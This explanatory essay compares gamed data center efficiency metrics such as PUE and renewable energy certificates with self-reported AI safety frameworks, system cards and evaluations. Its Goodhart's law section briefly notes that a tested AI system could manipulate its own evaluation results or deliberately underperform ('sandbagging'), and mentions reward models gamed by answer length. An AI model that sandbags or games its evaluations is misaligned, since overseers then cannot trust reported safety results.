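# What gamed data center efficiency metrics teach about industry-defined AI safety disclosures

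## Self-reported measures in data centers and in AI safety

Data centers are buildings full of servers that store files, run websites, and train and operate AI models. They use a great deal of electricity, and for some twenty years the companies that run them have published figures on how efficiently they use it and how clean it is. Frontier laboratories, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish accounts of how dangerous their models are and what they are doing about it. In both cases, the company that reports the result also does much of the measuring, and often helped decide what to measure. Companies have published energy figures for long enough to show where this arrangement works and where it fails, so the figures are a useful comparison for the much newer AI disclosures.

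### What the companies report

A data center's electricity powers its computing equipment (servers, storage and networking hardware) and the systems that keep that equipment running. IEEE's *Power Usage Effectiveness*, an overview from the engineers' professional body, lists these supporting systems as chillers, cooling towers, air handlers, backup power supplies, power distribution units, lighting and building controls. In the early 2000s, this overhead used on average about as much electricity as the computing equipment.

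Power usage effectiveness (PUE), the standard measure of that overhead, is the total energy a data center uses divided by the energy delivered to its computing equipment, so the ideal is 1.0. The other two measures concern where the energy comes from and what it emits. A renewable energy certificate is a tradable record that someone generated one megawatt-hour of renewable electricity. The generator can sell the certificate separately from the electricity, and a company that buys enough certificates can report that it runs on renewable power. A company that calls itself carbon neutral has usually also bought carbon offsets, which are credits for emissions avoided or removed elsewhere, to count against its remaining reported emissions.

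In AI safety, the basic document is the frontier safety framework, a laboratory's published policy on which capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework. When a laboratory releases a model, it usually also publishes a system card (Google calls it a model card) with the results of its safety evaluations, which test whether the model can do something dangerous, whether it tends to, and whether safeguards stop it. Some laboratories also publish risk reports, in which they argue how much danger their models pose at a given time. Unlike PUE, which is one number calculated with one formula, a risk report is an argument, so anyone who wants to dispute it has to examine the reasoning as well as the data.

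### Who wrote the rules

People often describe all of these as industry-defined. That is true of some of them and only partly true of others.

Among data center energy metrics, power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the closest parallel to self-reported AI safety measures. It first appeared in 2006, and The Green Grid, a consortium of technology companies, promoted it as a common measure. *Green Grid in The Data Center* (Needle, 2006) reported in April of that year that AMD, Hewlett-Packard, Sun Microsystems and IBM were funding the new group. The US Environmental Protection Agency had endorsed the group. eWeek's *Green Grid Plans First Technical Summit* (2007) listed eleven founding members, adding APC, Dell, Intel, Microsoft, Rackable Systems, SprayCool and VMware to the original four, and dated the formal launch to 26 February 2007. Presumably the other seven joined between the announcement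 and the launch. Most of the eleven were suppliers to data centers, and at least two, APC and SprayCool, sold power and cooling equipment that an operator might buy to improve its PUE.

Google did not join The Green Grid at first. InformationWeek's *The Green Grid Banks On Power Reduction* (2007) called it a notable holdout in a year when membership reached 92. Google had instead started the Climate Savers Computing Initiative with Intel. That group later merged into The Green Grid, as Data Center Knowledge's *The Green Grid and Climate Savers Will Merge* reported. An undated PowerPulse notice, *The Green Grid to Expand Board of Directors*, lists Google among the companies on the consortium's board. Since 2019 the consortium has been an affiliate of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association that works on public policy for the technology sector, according to The Green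 Grid's *About Us* page. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC had already published the formula as a standard in 2016.

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol has more mixed origins. Most large companies use its rules to count their emissions, including Scope 2 emissions, which come from producing the electricity, steam, heat or cooling that a company buys. A company can calculate these from the average emissions of the local grid or from the contracts and certificates it has bought. The Protocol's *About Us* page traces it to an agreement in late 1997 between the World Resources Institute, an environmental research group, and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development. Both are nonprofits, but the Council is an association of businesses. Their first steering group included both environmental organizations such as WWF and companies such as Shell. The first edition of the Corporate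 Standard came out in 2001.

Companies have helped fund the GHG Protocol throughout, but they have never been its only funders. Its *Funders* page lists six backers of the 2015 Scope 2 guidance: EY, H&M, Microsoft, Walmart, the British environment ministry and the US Environmental Protection Agency. Google, Meta and Microsoft are current funders, and Amazon is a recent one. The working group revising the Scope 2 rules has forty members, according to the *Our Governance* page, including one employee each from Google and Microsoft. The rest come from universities, energy companies, campaign groups and elsewhere.

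Business is more heavily represented on the senior bodies. The Kleinman Center's 2026 report *Governing the Greenhouse Gas Protocol* sorted the members of the two senior bodies by employer. Business and finance held five of the eleven seats on the Independent Standards Board, which decides the content of standards, and eight of the eleven on the Steering Committee, which appoints the Board and checks that it followed procedure. Academics held four Board seats, and environmental groups held none. A standard needs two-thirds of the Board, or eight votes, so the business members could not pass one by themselves. Either they or the academics could block one by voting together. The report's author, Danny Cullenward, was not neutral, since he was a member of the Board at the time and had filed a formal complaint about its conduct, but he took the affiliations from the members' official biographies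 and published the full list.

There is a case for involving companies in setting standards. In the World Resources Institute's *STATEMENT* (2026) on the governance of corporate standards, the institute's president, Ani Dasgupta, argued that even the strongest voluntary standard achieves little if nobody uses it. In 2023, 97 percent of the S&P 500 companies that reported to CDP, a body that collects environmental disclosures, used the Protocol. Dasgupta also said that no single industry should have disproportionate influence, and Cullenward disputes whether the Protocol meets that test.

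Government rules did much to establish renewable energy certificates. Texas and other US states required electricity suppliers to get a set share of their power from renewable sources, and certificates let suppliers prove they had complied. Companies with no such obligation then bought certificates to support their own claims. "Carbon neutral" had the least formal origin of the three, since companies were using the phrase before the British Standards Institution published a specification for it in 2010.

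AI safety frameworks fit the label "industry-defined" best, and in a narrower sense than PUE, because a single company writes each one. The laboratories do have a shared body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced on 26 July 2023, according to The Star's *Tech giants form AI group focused on ensuring safety* (2023). Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In mid-2025 the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page still listed only those six, and not xAI, which also publishes a framework. Applicants must show, among other things, a track record of safety, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025).

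But the Frontier Model Forum has not established a common measure for safety, as The Green Grid did for efficiency. Its technical report *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes the testing methods its members use and states that any method may be equally valid if it rigorously links evidence to conclusions about safety. That may be sensible in a young science, but it means that two laboratories can mean quite different things when they report that a model falls below a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous capability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards.

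Gallagher sharply criticizes this arrangement in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* but grants that there was a reasonable case for it, because the companies understood their systems best and conventional regulation could not keep up. Lawmakers have largely built on what the companies had written. California and New York have passed laws that require frontier companies to publish a framework and follow it, and both laws let the company decide most of what the framework contains.

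Microsoft was a founding member of both The Green Grid and the Forum. Google joined The Green Grid late and later helped found the Forum. Anthropic and OpenAI did not exist when The Green Grid began. The overlap with the Greenhouse Gas Protocol is larger, since four of the Forum's six members (Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft) have funded it. Several of the companies now writing safety frameworks have therefore long been subject to measures they helped to shape or pay for. Shared membership is not evidence that anyone carried habits from one field to the other.

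### What counts as gaming

Gaming means improving a reported figure without improving what it is meant to measure. It is easy to confuse with honest improvement, error and fraud. Suppose a city pays a bus company according to how many buses arrive on time. If the company hires more drivers and the buses arrive sooner, that is honest improvement. If the depot clock runs slow and makes the buses look more punctual than they are, that is an honest error. If a manager enters false arrival times, that is fraud. If the company adds ten minutes to the timetable, that is gaming, because more buses count as on time but passengers get home no sooner. Every recorded time is still true, and the company has broken no rule.

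Two tests separate these cases. The first is whether the figure is correct under the rule. Gamed figures pass this test, while erroneous and fraudulent ones fail. The second is whether what the figure is meant to measure has improved, and gamed figures fail this one. Motive matters only for telling fraud from error. A company can apply a rule in good faith, exactly as intended, and still report progress that exists only in its accounts. In practice the cases mix, and an operator may cut its cooling bill and change what it counts in the same year.

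Gamed figures and false figures need different remedies. An auditor who checks figures against the rule will catch errors and some fraud, but will rightly pass a gamed figure because it is correct under the rule. Only a better rule, or an auditor with authority to look beyond the existing one, can fix gaming. Gallagher warns that independent audits of AI will not solve much if the standards behind them lack substance.

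### Goodhart's law

Economists encountered the general problem long before data center operators did. Charles Goodhart, who worked on British monetary policy, wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", a line that *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes. The more familiar version of Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later distinguished four ways this happens.

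The mildest is regressional. A proxy, a quantity measured in place of another that is harder to measure, tracks its goal imperfectly, so whoever selects on the proxy also selects for the imperfection. A coach who drafts basketball players on height alone gets a very tall team and probably not a very good one. How much this matters depends on the size of the gap, and *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) works it out for a simple model:

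M = G + ξ

Here M is the measure, G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy between them. If the discrepancies follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, very large ones are extremely rare and the damage is slight. When G and ξ are independent, both normal and equally spread out, each extra point on M still comes with half a point of G on average. But if the discrepancies follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal has, enormous ones occur occasionally. Among the top scores, the correlation between M and G then turns negative, and chasing the highest score does harm. The popular version of the law is therefore too strong for some measures and about right for others.

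In the extremal variant, the proxy tracks the goal over the usual range but not outside it. People who sleep eight hours a night tend to be healthier than people who sleep five, but someone who sleeps fifteen is probably ill. *Embedded Agency* treats this variant as harder to anticipate than the regressional one, because the proxy seems to work well until it leaves the usual range.

The causal variant arises when a proxy correlates with a goal but does not cause it. Good essays are often long because their writers had plenty to say. A teacher who therefore demands longer essays will get them, but they won't necessarily be better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses a similar example for AI, in which a system that learns to score answers by length ends up selecting long answers that are no better.

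In the last variant, the adversarial one, someone manipulates the proxy for their own ends. The bus company's timetable is an example, as is most of what people call gaming. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) notes that Manheim and Garrabrant divide this variant further by how both the regulator and the regulated party behave, so the blame need not fall on one side. The other three variants can ruin a measure without anyone gaming it, so a misleading figure is not in itself a sign of bad faith.

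In AI safety testing, unlike in data center energy measurement, the system being tested could itself manipulate the result. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* thought its 2022 models were too weak to do this, but expected that later systems might manage it. The Forum's testing report already says that when a model scores low, developers should check whether it was deliberately underperforming, or "sandbagging".

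### Four questions to put to a measure

Every measure has a boundary between what it counts and what it leaves out. PUE leaves out whether the servers do anything useful with their electricity. A test of a model's biology knowledge leaves out what the model could do with better tools, or if testers put more effort into elicitation, which means drawing out the most a model can do.

Companies in both industries claim credit based on measures they report themselves. A data center company that buys renewable energy certificates claims clean power from someone else's wind farm, possibly on another grid and at another hour of the day. A laboratory whose model fails a set of dangerous tasks may claim that the model is safe to release, which is much more than the test result alone supports.

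An international standards process now governs changes to the PUE rule, and changing the Scope 2 rule takes eight votes on a board of eleven, whereas an AI laboratory can rewrite its own safety framework.

Outsiders can check a data center's electricity use by reading the meter, if they have access to the building. To check a safety evaluation by rerunning it, they need access to the model, which only the laboratory can grant if the model is unreleased.

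## Power usage effectiveness and the choice of what to count

Power usage effectiveness is a site's total energy divided by the energy that reaches its computing equipment. Operators should measure it over a full year because cooling takes more electricity in summer than in winter. Overhead counts only toward the total, while all energy used inside the equipment, including by a server's own fans, counts toward both numbers.

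### A worked example

Suppose a site draws a steady 1,500 kilowatts (kW), of which 1,000 kW reaches the servers, storage and network equipment. The other 500 kW runs the chillers, air handlers and lights, or is lost as heat in transformers, cables and backup batteries. The site's PUE is 1,500 ÷ 1,000, or 1.50.

Suppose 50 kW of that overhead is lost in the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), the battery system that keeps the servers running during a power cut. The operator replaces the central battery room with smaller units in the server racks, and these units lose the same 50 kW. The racks now draw 1,050 kW, so PUE falls to 1.43 even though the site still draws 1,500 kW.

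Suppose instead that the operator leaves the batteries alone and removes the servers' internal fans, which draw 80 kW, because the room's cooling system can manage without them. The site's draw falls by about 5 percent, to 1,420 kW. But the computing equipment also draws 80 kW less, so PUE rises to 1.54 (1,420 ÷ 920). Subtracting the same amount from the numerator and denominator of a fraction larger than one always makes it larger. Saving energy inside the servers therefore worsens PUE unless the overhead shrinks in the same proportion.

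Both cases have real counterparts. Malcolm Howe, a partner at the engineering firm Cundall, told the trade publication Data Center Dynamics that operators can improve their PUE immediately by moving battery backup into the racks, without changing the site's performance. Howe called this sort of thing "creative accountancy" and also estimated that fans take as much as 10 percent of the power delivered to the computing equipment in a conventional air-cooled rack, so the 80 kW in the example is realistic.

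### Counting the losses inside the servers

Engineers proposed a fix early on. Patterson, Poole and colleagues (2011), in *TUE, a new energy-efficiency metric applied at ORNL's Jaguar*, applied the logic of PUE a second time, inside the equipment. Their first ratio, ITUE, divides the energy that enters the computing equipment by the energy that reaches the components that compute, such as processors and memory. Multiplying it by PUE gives total-power usage effectiveness:

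TUE = PUE × ITUE = energy the whole data center uses ÷ energy that reaches the computing components

If the fans are the only loss inside the servers in the worked example, 920 kW reaches the components in all three versions of the site, which compare as follows.

| | Whole site | Computing equipment | Computing components | PUE | TUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original site | 1,500 kW | 1,000 kW | 920 kW | 1.50 | 1.63 |
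| Battery losses moved into racks | 1,500 kW | 1,050 kW | 920 kW | 1.43 | 1.63 |
| Server fans removed | 1,420 kW | 920 kW | 920 kW | 1.54 | 1.54 |

TUE stays put when the operator only moves a loss, and improves when the operator removes one.

Patterson and colleagues made the same point with three imaginary data centers that do identical work. One has fans in both the building and the servers, one only in the servers, and one only in the building. The site with fans only in the servers will probably report the lowest PUE and the site with fans only in the building the highest, but that ranking doesn't show which uses the least energy. They also compared two kinds of server that each feed 198 watts to their components. The cheaper kind draws 330 watts, and the kind with better fans, power supplies and voltage regulators draws 266. In a site with 10,000 servers and the same overhead either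 way, the better servers cut total power from about 5.3 to 4.7 megawatts, but PUE rises from 1.6 to 1.74 while TUE falls from 2.67 to 2.33.

The data needed to calculate TUE is hard to get. When the group tried it on Jaguar, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, they could measure power only at the level of whole cabinets. The remaining losses occurred on the circuit boards, whose efficiency ratings manufacturers often treat as trade secrets. The group used figures from comparable machines and estimated an ITUE of 1.49. Multiplying that by the building's PUE of 1.25 gave a TUE of 1.86, which means the PUE reflected less than half of the losses.

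TUE also has a milder version of the original fault. If someone fits a server with processors that need less power and changes nothing else, TUE goes up. A company that rents out space to customers who bring their own servers often can't see inside those servers. Data Center Dynamics gives this as a reason for the slow uptake of TUE.

### Where the meter goes

In January 2010, industry and government bodies including The Green Grid, the Uptime Institute, the US Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency agreed on common rules for PUE. Their task force's final version, Energy Star's *Recommendations for Measuring and Reporting Overall Data Center Efficiency*, appeared in May 2011 and set out four categories of measurement.

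| Category | Meter for computing energy | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Output of the UPS | Peak demand only |
| 1 | Output of the UPS | Twelve months |
| 2 | Output of the power distribution units, which split the supply among the racks | Twelve months |
| 3 | Input of the computing equipment itself | Twelve months |

The choice of meter can change the PUE of an unchanged building. Suppose that 30 kW of the original site's overhead is lost in cables and transformers between the UPS and the servers. A Category 3 meter reads 1,000 kW, which gives a PUE of 1.50. A Category 1 meter, further upstream, reads 1,030 kW, which gives 1.46. Both figures follow the recommendations, so a PUE quoted without its category is incomplete. The task force knew that Category 3 was the most accurate, but it accepted the others so that operators with few meters could take part, and it urged the industry to move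 toward metering at the equipment.

These rules also help decide whether a lower PUE from rack batteries is gaming or error. The recommendations classify battery backup as overhead, so an operator who meters upstream of the racks should measure the battery losses and subtract them from the reading. But if the battery is inside the server, its losses count as computing even under Category 3. The lower PUE is then correct, and an auditor would have to accept it.

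The task force also closed several gaps in the total. Operators must count natural gas, fuel oil and any chilled water they buy, as well as electricity. Otherwise a site that bought its cooling from a neighboring plant could leave out most of its overhead. Operators must also count offices, lobbies and bathrooms that serve only the data center, but they may leave out facilities it shares with the rest of a larger building. Power from solar panels or wind turbines counts in full, because PUE concerns how a site uses energy, not where the energy comes from.

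Operators found other ways to make their PUE look better. Ian Bitterlin, who coined the phrase "PUE abuse", collected examples in the trade magazine The Energyst. Companies advertise a PUE for a building that has not opened, although the metric requires a full year of operation. A design value also tends to assume well-filled halls, and a new data center usually fills slowly. One operator issued a press release on a cold January day in Amsterdam to announce a PUE of 1.09 for "a whole 24-hour period". A social network powered its LED lights through network cables, which saved energy and copper but also counted the lighting as computing load. Others subtracted electricity they had generated on site and claimed a PUE below 1.0, which is impossible under the definition. A site in the California desert with a 5 kW load reached a PUE of zero using solar panels and a battery.

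These are one engineer's anecdotes, mostly without names, and they don't show how common each practice is. Google's published figures, however, show how much choosing a convenient season can change the reported PUE. At its site in Storey County, Nevada, the company reported a PUE of 1.12 for the first quarter of 2024 and 1.22 for the third.

### Google's boundary

Google has described in unusual detail what it counts when calculating PUE. Google (2012) reported an average PUE of 1.14 across its data centers for 2011, including the oil and gas that heat its offices. It wrote that it could have reported 1.06 at its most efficient location if it had counted only the data center and cooling equipment.

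That comparison sets an average for all sites against the best single site, so it exaggerates the boundary's effect. A fairer comparison uses Google's own records, which show that its best sites had a twelve-month PUE of 1.11 in 2011 with everything counted. If the 1.06 figure refers to one of those sites over the same period, the looser boundary would have left out 5 of the 11 points of overhead there, or nearly half.

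According to Google's *Helping businesses save energy in the cloud*, a later page with figures up to 2024, the company meters electricity on the utility's side of the substation, so it counts losses in the substation's transformers. It also counts the loss in a server's power cord as overhead, which is slightly stricter than Category 3. The page repeats the claim that Google's best site could report less than 1.06 under "an interpretation commonly used in the industry", but doesn't name anyone who uses it. The comparison was probably out of date by then, because Google's second site at The Dalles, Oregon, reached 1.06 in 2024 with everything counted.

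Google's average still covers only large data centers that have reached stable operation, and new ones usually do worse. Google's *Growing the internet while reducing energy consumption* lists a new London site at 1.26 in its first quarterly figures for 2026, against an average of 1.08. Leaving out a half-empty building is defensible because its PUE reflects how empty it is, but this is still a choice about what to count, and Google states it openly. Google's boundary also stops at the server, as PUE itself does, so energy used by fans and lost in other ways inside the server counts as computing.

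Google also uses PUE to compare itself with the rest of the industry. Its *Driving sustainable innovation for society* claims 83 percent less overhead energy than the industry average. This figure compares Google's overhead of 0.09 with an overhead of 0.54, taken from an industry average PUE of 1.54 in a 2025 survey. But the survey average gives a small server room the same weight as an enormous campus, whereas Google weights its own average by energy. Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) gives an average of 1.36 when larger facilities count for more. Compared with that average, Google's overhead is 75 percent lower, which is still a large advantage.

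### From a tool for engineers to a legal limit

People in the industry anticipated this use of PUE. Uptime Institute's *PUE* (2020) describes a 2007 Green Grid meeting in Santa Clara, California, where experts lined up to comment on the new measure. By its account, the clearest message was that nobody should use PUE to compare data centers or treat it as a standard to pursue for recognition. Uptime, which advises and certifies data centers, had a stake in the story because its founders were among those in line.

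The Green Grid's early papers were less cautious. According to Mission Critical's *The Green Grid Data Center Power Efficiency Metrics*, the group's first paper, from February 2007, offered PUE as a way for operators to estimate their efficiency and "compare the results against other data centers". Comparison was therefore one of PUE's original purposes, not just the industry's misuse of a private engineering tool, and the warnings against it came alongside or later.

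Those warnings have a sound technical basis. Cooling takes more energy in a hot climate, and sites with more backup equipment lose more energy through that equipment. Google's second Singapore site had a PUE of 1.14 in early 2026 and its site in Lancaster, Ohio, had one of 1.04, even though Google calculated both the same way. A customer who chose between them on PUE alone would partly be comparing their climates.

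The Green Grid tried to limit the damage but sent mixed signals. Silicon UK's *Don’t Use PUE To Compare Data Centres, Says Green Grid* reported from an online conference that Vic Smith of Dell, a senior member of the group, insisted PUE was not for comparing data centers, yet was pleased that several operators were quoting low scores. BusinessGreen's *Green Grid seeks to rein in misuse of PUE energy efficiency rating* reported that the group also published a white paper warning firms that not all PUE figures were comparable. In Bitterlin's view, the second version of the group's rules closed all the loopholes in the definition, so an operator who left things out could no longer blame a vague rule.

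Companies continued to compete on PUE even after its definitions improved. Howe told Data Center Dynamics that operators had seized on PUE as a marketing tool and that customers had gone along by writing PUE requirements into their tenders. The US Environmental Protection Agency also encouraged comparison by making PUE the basis of its Energy Star label for data centers, as Mission Critical reported, even though the task force it belonged to advised caution in comparing sites.

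Regulators then made a low PUE a condition of operating. *Beijing Bans Data Centers with High PUE* (Sverdlik, 2016) relayed a report that the city had banned data centers with a PUE above 1.5, when most in China ran at about 2.2. An industry representative said some companies had already left the city because of the restrictions. Moving an inefficient data center out of Beijing improves the city's figures but doesn't necessarily save any energy.

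National rules followed. Judge (2025), in *China*, lists the limits as they stood in November 2025:

| Where | New data centers | Existing data centers |
|---|---|---|
| China | Below 1.3 by 2025 for large sites; 1.25 or lower in national hubs | Below 1.5 by the end of 2025 |
| Germany | 1.2 within two years of opening, for sites that open after 2026 | 1.5 by 2027, then 1.3 by 2030 |
| European Union (proposed) | Design value of 1.3 from 2027; 1.4 in operation within three years | 1.5 by 2030 |

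The European proposal would initially accept a design value, which Bitterlin counts among the abuses of PUE, but would later replace it with a measured one. In China, provinces may offer cheaper electricity to new projects that plan to meet the targets, so a promised PUE can earn a discount before the site starts operating.

An operator near a legal limit has a reason to understate its PUE, but neither Sverdlik nor Judge names one that did so to comply. The closest example is another of Bitterlin's anecdotes, about a visit to a large data center in Germany where the server cabinets lacked blanking plates, the cheap panels that stop cold air from leaking through empty slots. Bitterlin understood that the operator was saving this easy improvement until European rules demanded one. If so, the operator wasted electricity to have a poor starting point, but nobody reported a false figure. Whether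 governments check the figures they now require depends on their reporting and audit rules.

### What PUE achieved

The case for PUE rests mainly on improvements in cooling. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) puts the average PUE at 2.50 in 2007, 1.98 in 2011, 1.65 in 2014 and 1.52 in 2026. A site with 1,000 kW of computing equipment would draw 2,500 kW at the 2007 average and 1,520 kW, or 39 percent less, at the 2026 average.

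Relabeling cannot explain a fall of that size. To get from 2.50 to 1.52 by relabeling alone, an operator would have to count about 645 kW of overhead as computing, and rack batteries could account for only a small part of that. Donnellan and colleagues attribute the early gains to fairly cheap measures. Operators let the air run warmer, walled off the hot aisles between racks from the cold ones, fitted blanking plates, tuned their cooling controls, and bought more efficient motors and power distribution.

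The estimated reduction may be somewhat too large. Operators reported the figures themselves, and the sample changed over the years. The starting point is also uncertain, since the IEEE overview puts overhead about equal to computing energy in the early 2000s, which implies a PUE of around 2.0. Warmer air can also make server fans use more electricity. That electricity counts as computing, so PUE improves even though the fans use up part of the saving. None of this seems likely to eliminate a reduction this large.

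It is harder to say how much credit PUE deserves. Operators pay for their electricity and would have cut some of this waste anyway. But according to the survey, operators first found out how inefficient they were in the years before 2014, and PUE must have helped, since anyone could calculate it from two meters. Patterson and colleagues, in the same paper that set out PUE's faults, credited its widespread use with the industry's attention to efficiency. Gérard Thibault, an executive at the data center company Kao Data, defended PUE to Data Center Dynamics as practical. He said it works for old and new buildings alike, while older sites may be unable to measure anything more detailed.

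Average PUE has hardly changed since 2014. It was 1.67 in 2019, a little higher than five years before, and has fallen slightly since. Most operators had already taken the cheap measures, and further gains come mainly from new buildings, while many old ones stay in use. The best new sites have so little overhead that small changes in what they count matter a great deal. If a site with 1,000 kW of computing equipment and a PUE of 1.10 moves 50 kW of battery losses into the racks, its PUE falls to 1.05 and its reported overhead falls by half. At a site with a PUE of 1.50, the same move cuts reported overhead by only about a seventh. PUE was a good guide when data centers used more energy on overhead than on computing, but it becomes easier to distort as they become more efficient.

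Liquid cooling adds to the problem. Systems that carry coolant directly to the chips lower PUE because the building needs much less power for cooling. They also let operators remove the server fans, which saves power but raises PUE. Jacqueline Davis of Uptime, quoted by Data Center Dynamics, says most such systems have a partial PUE (the ratio for one subsystem) of 1.02 to 1.03. Davis expects sites that use them to have almost identical scores, and thinks PUE may eventually become obsolete as a result.

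### Work, water and carbon

PUE counts every kilowatt-hour that reaches a server as useful, even if the server is idle. Bitterlin estimated in about 2017 that the average server ran at around 10 percent of its capacity, and that an idle one still drew about 35 percent of its full power. Bitterlin wrote that a data center with a PUE of 2.0 and servers at 60 percent of capacity would be far better than one with a PUE of 1.1 and servers at 10 percent. A rough calculation supports this. If a server's power rises in a straight line from 35 percent when idle to 100 percent at full load, the first site uses about 2.5 units of energy for each unit of work, and the second about 4.6.

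Bitterlin suspected that PUE was meant to direct attention toward the building and away from inefficient, underused servers, which the computer industry preferred not to discuss. This is plausible, since The Green Grid's founders included several makers of chips and servers. But Bitterlin offered it only as a personal view, and there is an innocent explanation. Patterson and colleagues wanted a measure of useful work per unit of energy, like miles per gallon, but nobody had managed to define useful work across tasks as different as serving web pages and simulating the weather. Patterson also worked for Intel, one of those founders, yet TUE would have exposed the losses that Bitterlin thought the industry wanted to hide.

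Useful work is hard to define, but that does not excuse operators from measuring how busy their servers are, which the equipment can easily record. In the 2026 survey, 79 percent of operators tracked PUE. Only about 42 percent tracked server utilization, even after Donnellan and colleagues excluded companies that rent space to others and cannot see the data. About 21 percent shared utilization data with third parties. Customers and regulators ask for PUE but mostly not for utilization.

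Water is a more direct trade-off, because an operator can improve PUE by cooling with evaporating water, which takes less electricity than running chillers. Water use has a separate measure, water usage effectiveness (WUE), in liters per kilowatt-hour of computing energy. For WUE, a company can count all the water it takes in or only the part it doesn't return. *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, a 2026 review on the blog of the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey, found that thirteen of the top twenty operators published averages for both PUE and WUE, while the other seven did not publish WUE. Amazon Web Services, which had the lowest reported WUE, paid for the review, though its authors state that they kept full control over the analysis.

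PUE also leaves out how clean the electricity is. GreenMonk's *Power Usage Efficiency (PUE) is a poor data center metric* illustrates this with three sites, using figures from Liam Newcombe of the software company Romonet. Multiplying a site's PUE by the carbon dioxide its supplier emits per kilowatt-hour gives its emissions per kilowatt-hour of computing energy. A site with a PUE of 1.2 on coal-heavy power, at 0.8 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, emits 0.96 kilograms. A site with a PUE of 1.5 and an average supplier, at 0.5, emits 0.75. A site with a much worse PUE of 3.0 emits only 0.6, because its power is mostly renewable or nuclear, at 0.2. These results count the emissions from the power each supplier generates, but a company that buys renewable energy certificates can report a much lower figure.

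## Renewable energy certificates and the 100 percent renewable claim

Nobody can trace electricity from a particular power plant to a particular customer. Once a wind farm's output enters the grid, it mixes with the output of every other plant, so even a data center next door draws the same mixture as everyone else. Renewable energy certificates address this by separating each megawatt-hour (MWh) of wind power from the right to call it renewable, so the farm's owner can sell the two to unrelated buyers.

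### How companies buy certificates

The owner first registers the wind farm with a tracking system, which records who holds each certificate. The system receives the farm's meter readings and issues one numbered certificate for each MWh. The certificate records which plant generated the power, what kind of plant it is and when it ran, usually to the month. The owner can then sell the certificate to a broker, a utility or a company. To claim the MWh, the final buyer retires the certificate, which permanently removes it from sale and stops a second company from claiming the same MWh. Europe's equivalents are called guarantees of origin. Companies that operate in many countries tend to use the general term "energy attribute certificate".

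A company can buy certificates on their own, and the industry calls these "unbundled". They often come from plants that have been running for years. Microsoft's *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026) uses the narrower term "spot" for unbundled certificates that a company buys without going through a utility, on contracts that complete delivery within two years of signing.

A power purchase agreement is a much larger commitment. The company agrees to pay a fixed price for a project's output, typically for 10 to 20 years and often before the project is built, and usually receives the certificates too. The developer can borrow against that promised income. Many of these agreements are purely financial. If the company guarantees a wind farm $40 per MWh, it pays the farm $10 per MWh when the market price is $30, and the farm pays it $10 when the market price is $50. The farm sells its electricity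 on its local grid, which may be a thousand miles from the company's data centers.

In its emissions accounts, a company can count each MWh as zero-emission whether the certificate came from a forty-year-old dam or from a wind farm that exists only because the company agreed to pay for it.

### Two methods for the same electricity

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol's 2015 guidance requires companies to report their Scope 2 emissions both from grid averages (the location-based method) and from their own contracts and certificates (the market-based method). Companies must use the market-based method wherever information about such contracts exists, according to GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026). In simplified form:

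Location-based emissions = electricity used × average emissions rate of the grid

Market-based emissions = (electricity used − electricity covered by certificates) × emissions rate of the remaining supply

The last term in the market-based formula can leave emissions uncounted. Suppose a grid supplies 10,000 MWh a day and emits 4,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, an average of 0.4 tonnes per MWh. Solar farms generate 2,400 of those MWh, and one company buys all their certificates and reports no emissions. If everyone else on the grid applies the grid average to the other 7,600 MWh, they report 3,040 tonnes, and 960 tonnes go unreported. To avoid this, they have to use the "residual mix", the emissions rate of the power that nobody has claimed. Here it is 4,000 ÷ 7,600, or about 0.53 tonnes per MWh, which brings the reported total back to 4,000 tonnes.

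Complete residual mix figures exist for Europe but not for most other places. Alphabet, Google's parent company, warns in Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report* that the lack of these figures elsewhere may lead to double counting between electricity consumers. Amazon uses a partial residual mix for the United States, which accounts only for certificates sold under one certification program.

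### A solar-powered data center at night

The larger problem is timing. Suppose a data center draws 100 megawatts (MW) day and night, or 2,400 MWh a day. It buys all the certificates from a solar farm on the same grid. The farm generates 300 MW for eight hours a day and nothing for the other sixteen, which also comes to 2,400 MWh. The grid emits an average of 0.4 tonnes per MWh. Assume every day of the year is the same.

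Over the year, the certificates equal the electricity used, so the company can report that it is 100 percent renewable and has no market-based emissions. Hourly matching means counting clean electricity only against consumption in the same hour. The credit for each hour is whichever is smaller, the electricity used or the clean electricity bought:

Credit = sum over all hours of min(electricity used, clean electricity bought)

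During the eight sunny hours, the data center uses 800 MWh, and the solar farm covers all of it. The farm's other 1,600 MWh go to other customers on the grid and earn no credit. For the remaining sixteen hours, the data center uses 1,600 MWh of ordinary grid power.

| Method | Clean electricity credited | Share of use | Emissions per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location-based | None beyond the grid average | – | 960 tonnes |
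| Market-based, annual | 2,400 MWh | 100% | 0 tonnes |
| Market-based, hourly | 800 MWh | 33% | 640 tonnes |

To raise the hourly figure, the company would have to store the surplus in batteries, buy power from plants that run at night or move some of its computing to the daytime. Buying twice as many solar certificates would not raise it. Annual accounting gives the company no reason to improve the hourly figure, because by the annual measure the company has already reached 100 percent.

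Some certificates now record the hour the electricity was generated. Trellis' *Google’s AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals* reports that Google began using these "granular certificates" in 2025. The GHG Protocol has proposed hourly matching for large companies but has not adopted it.

### What Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta report

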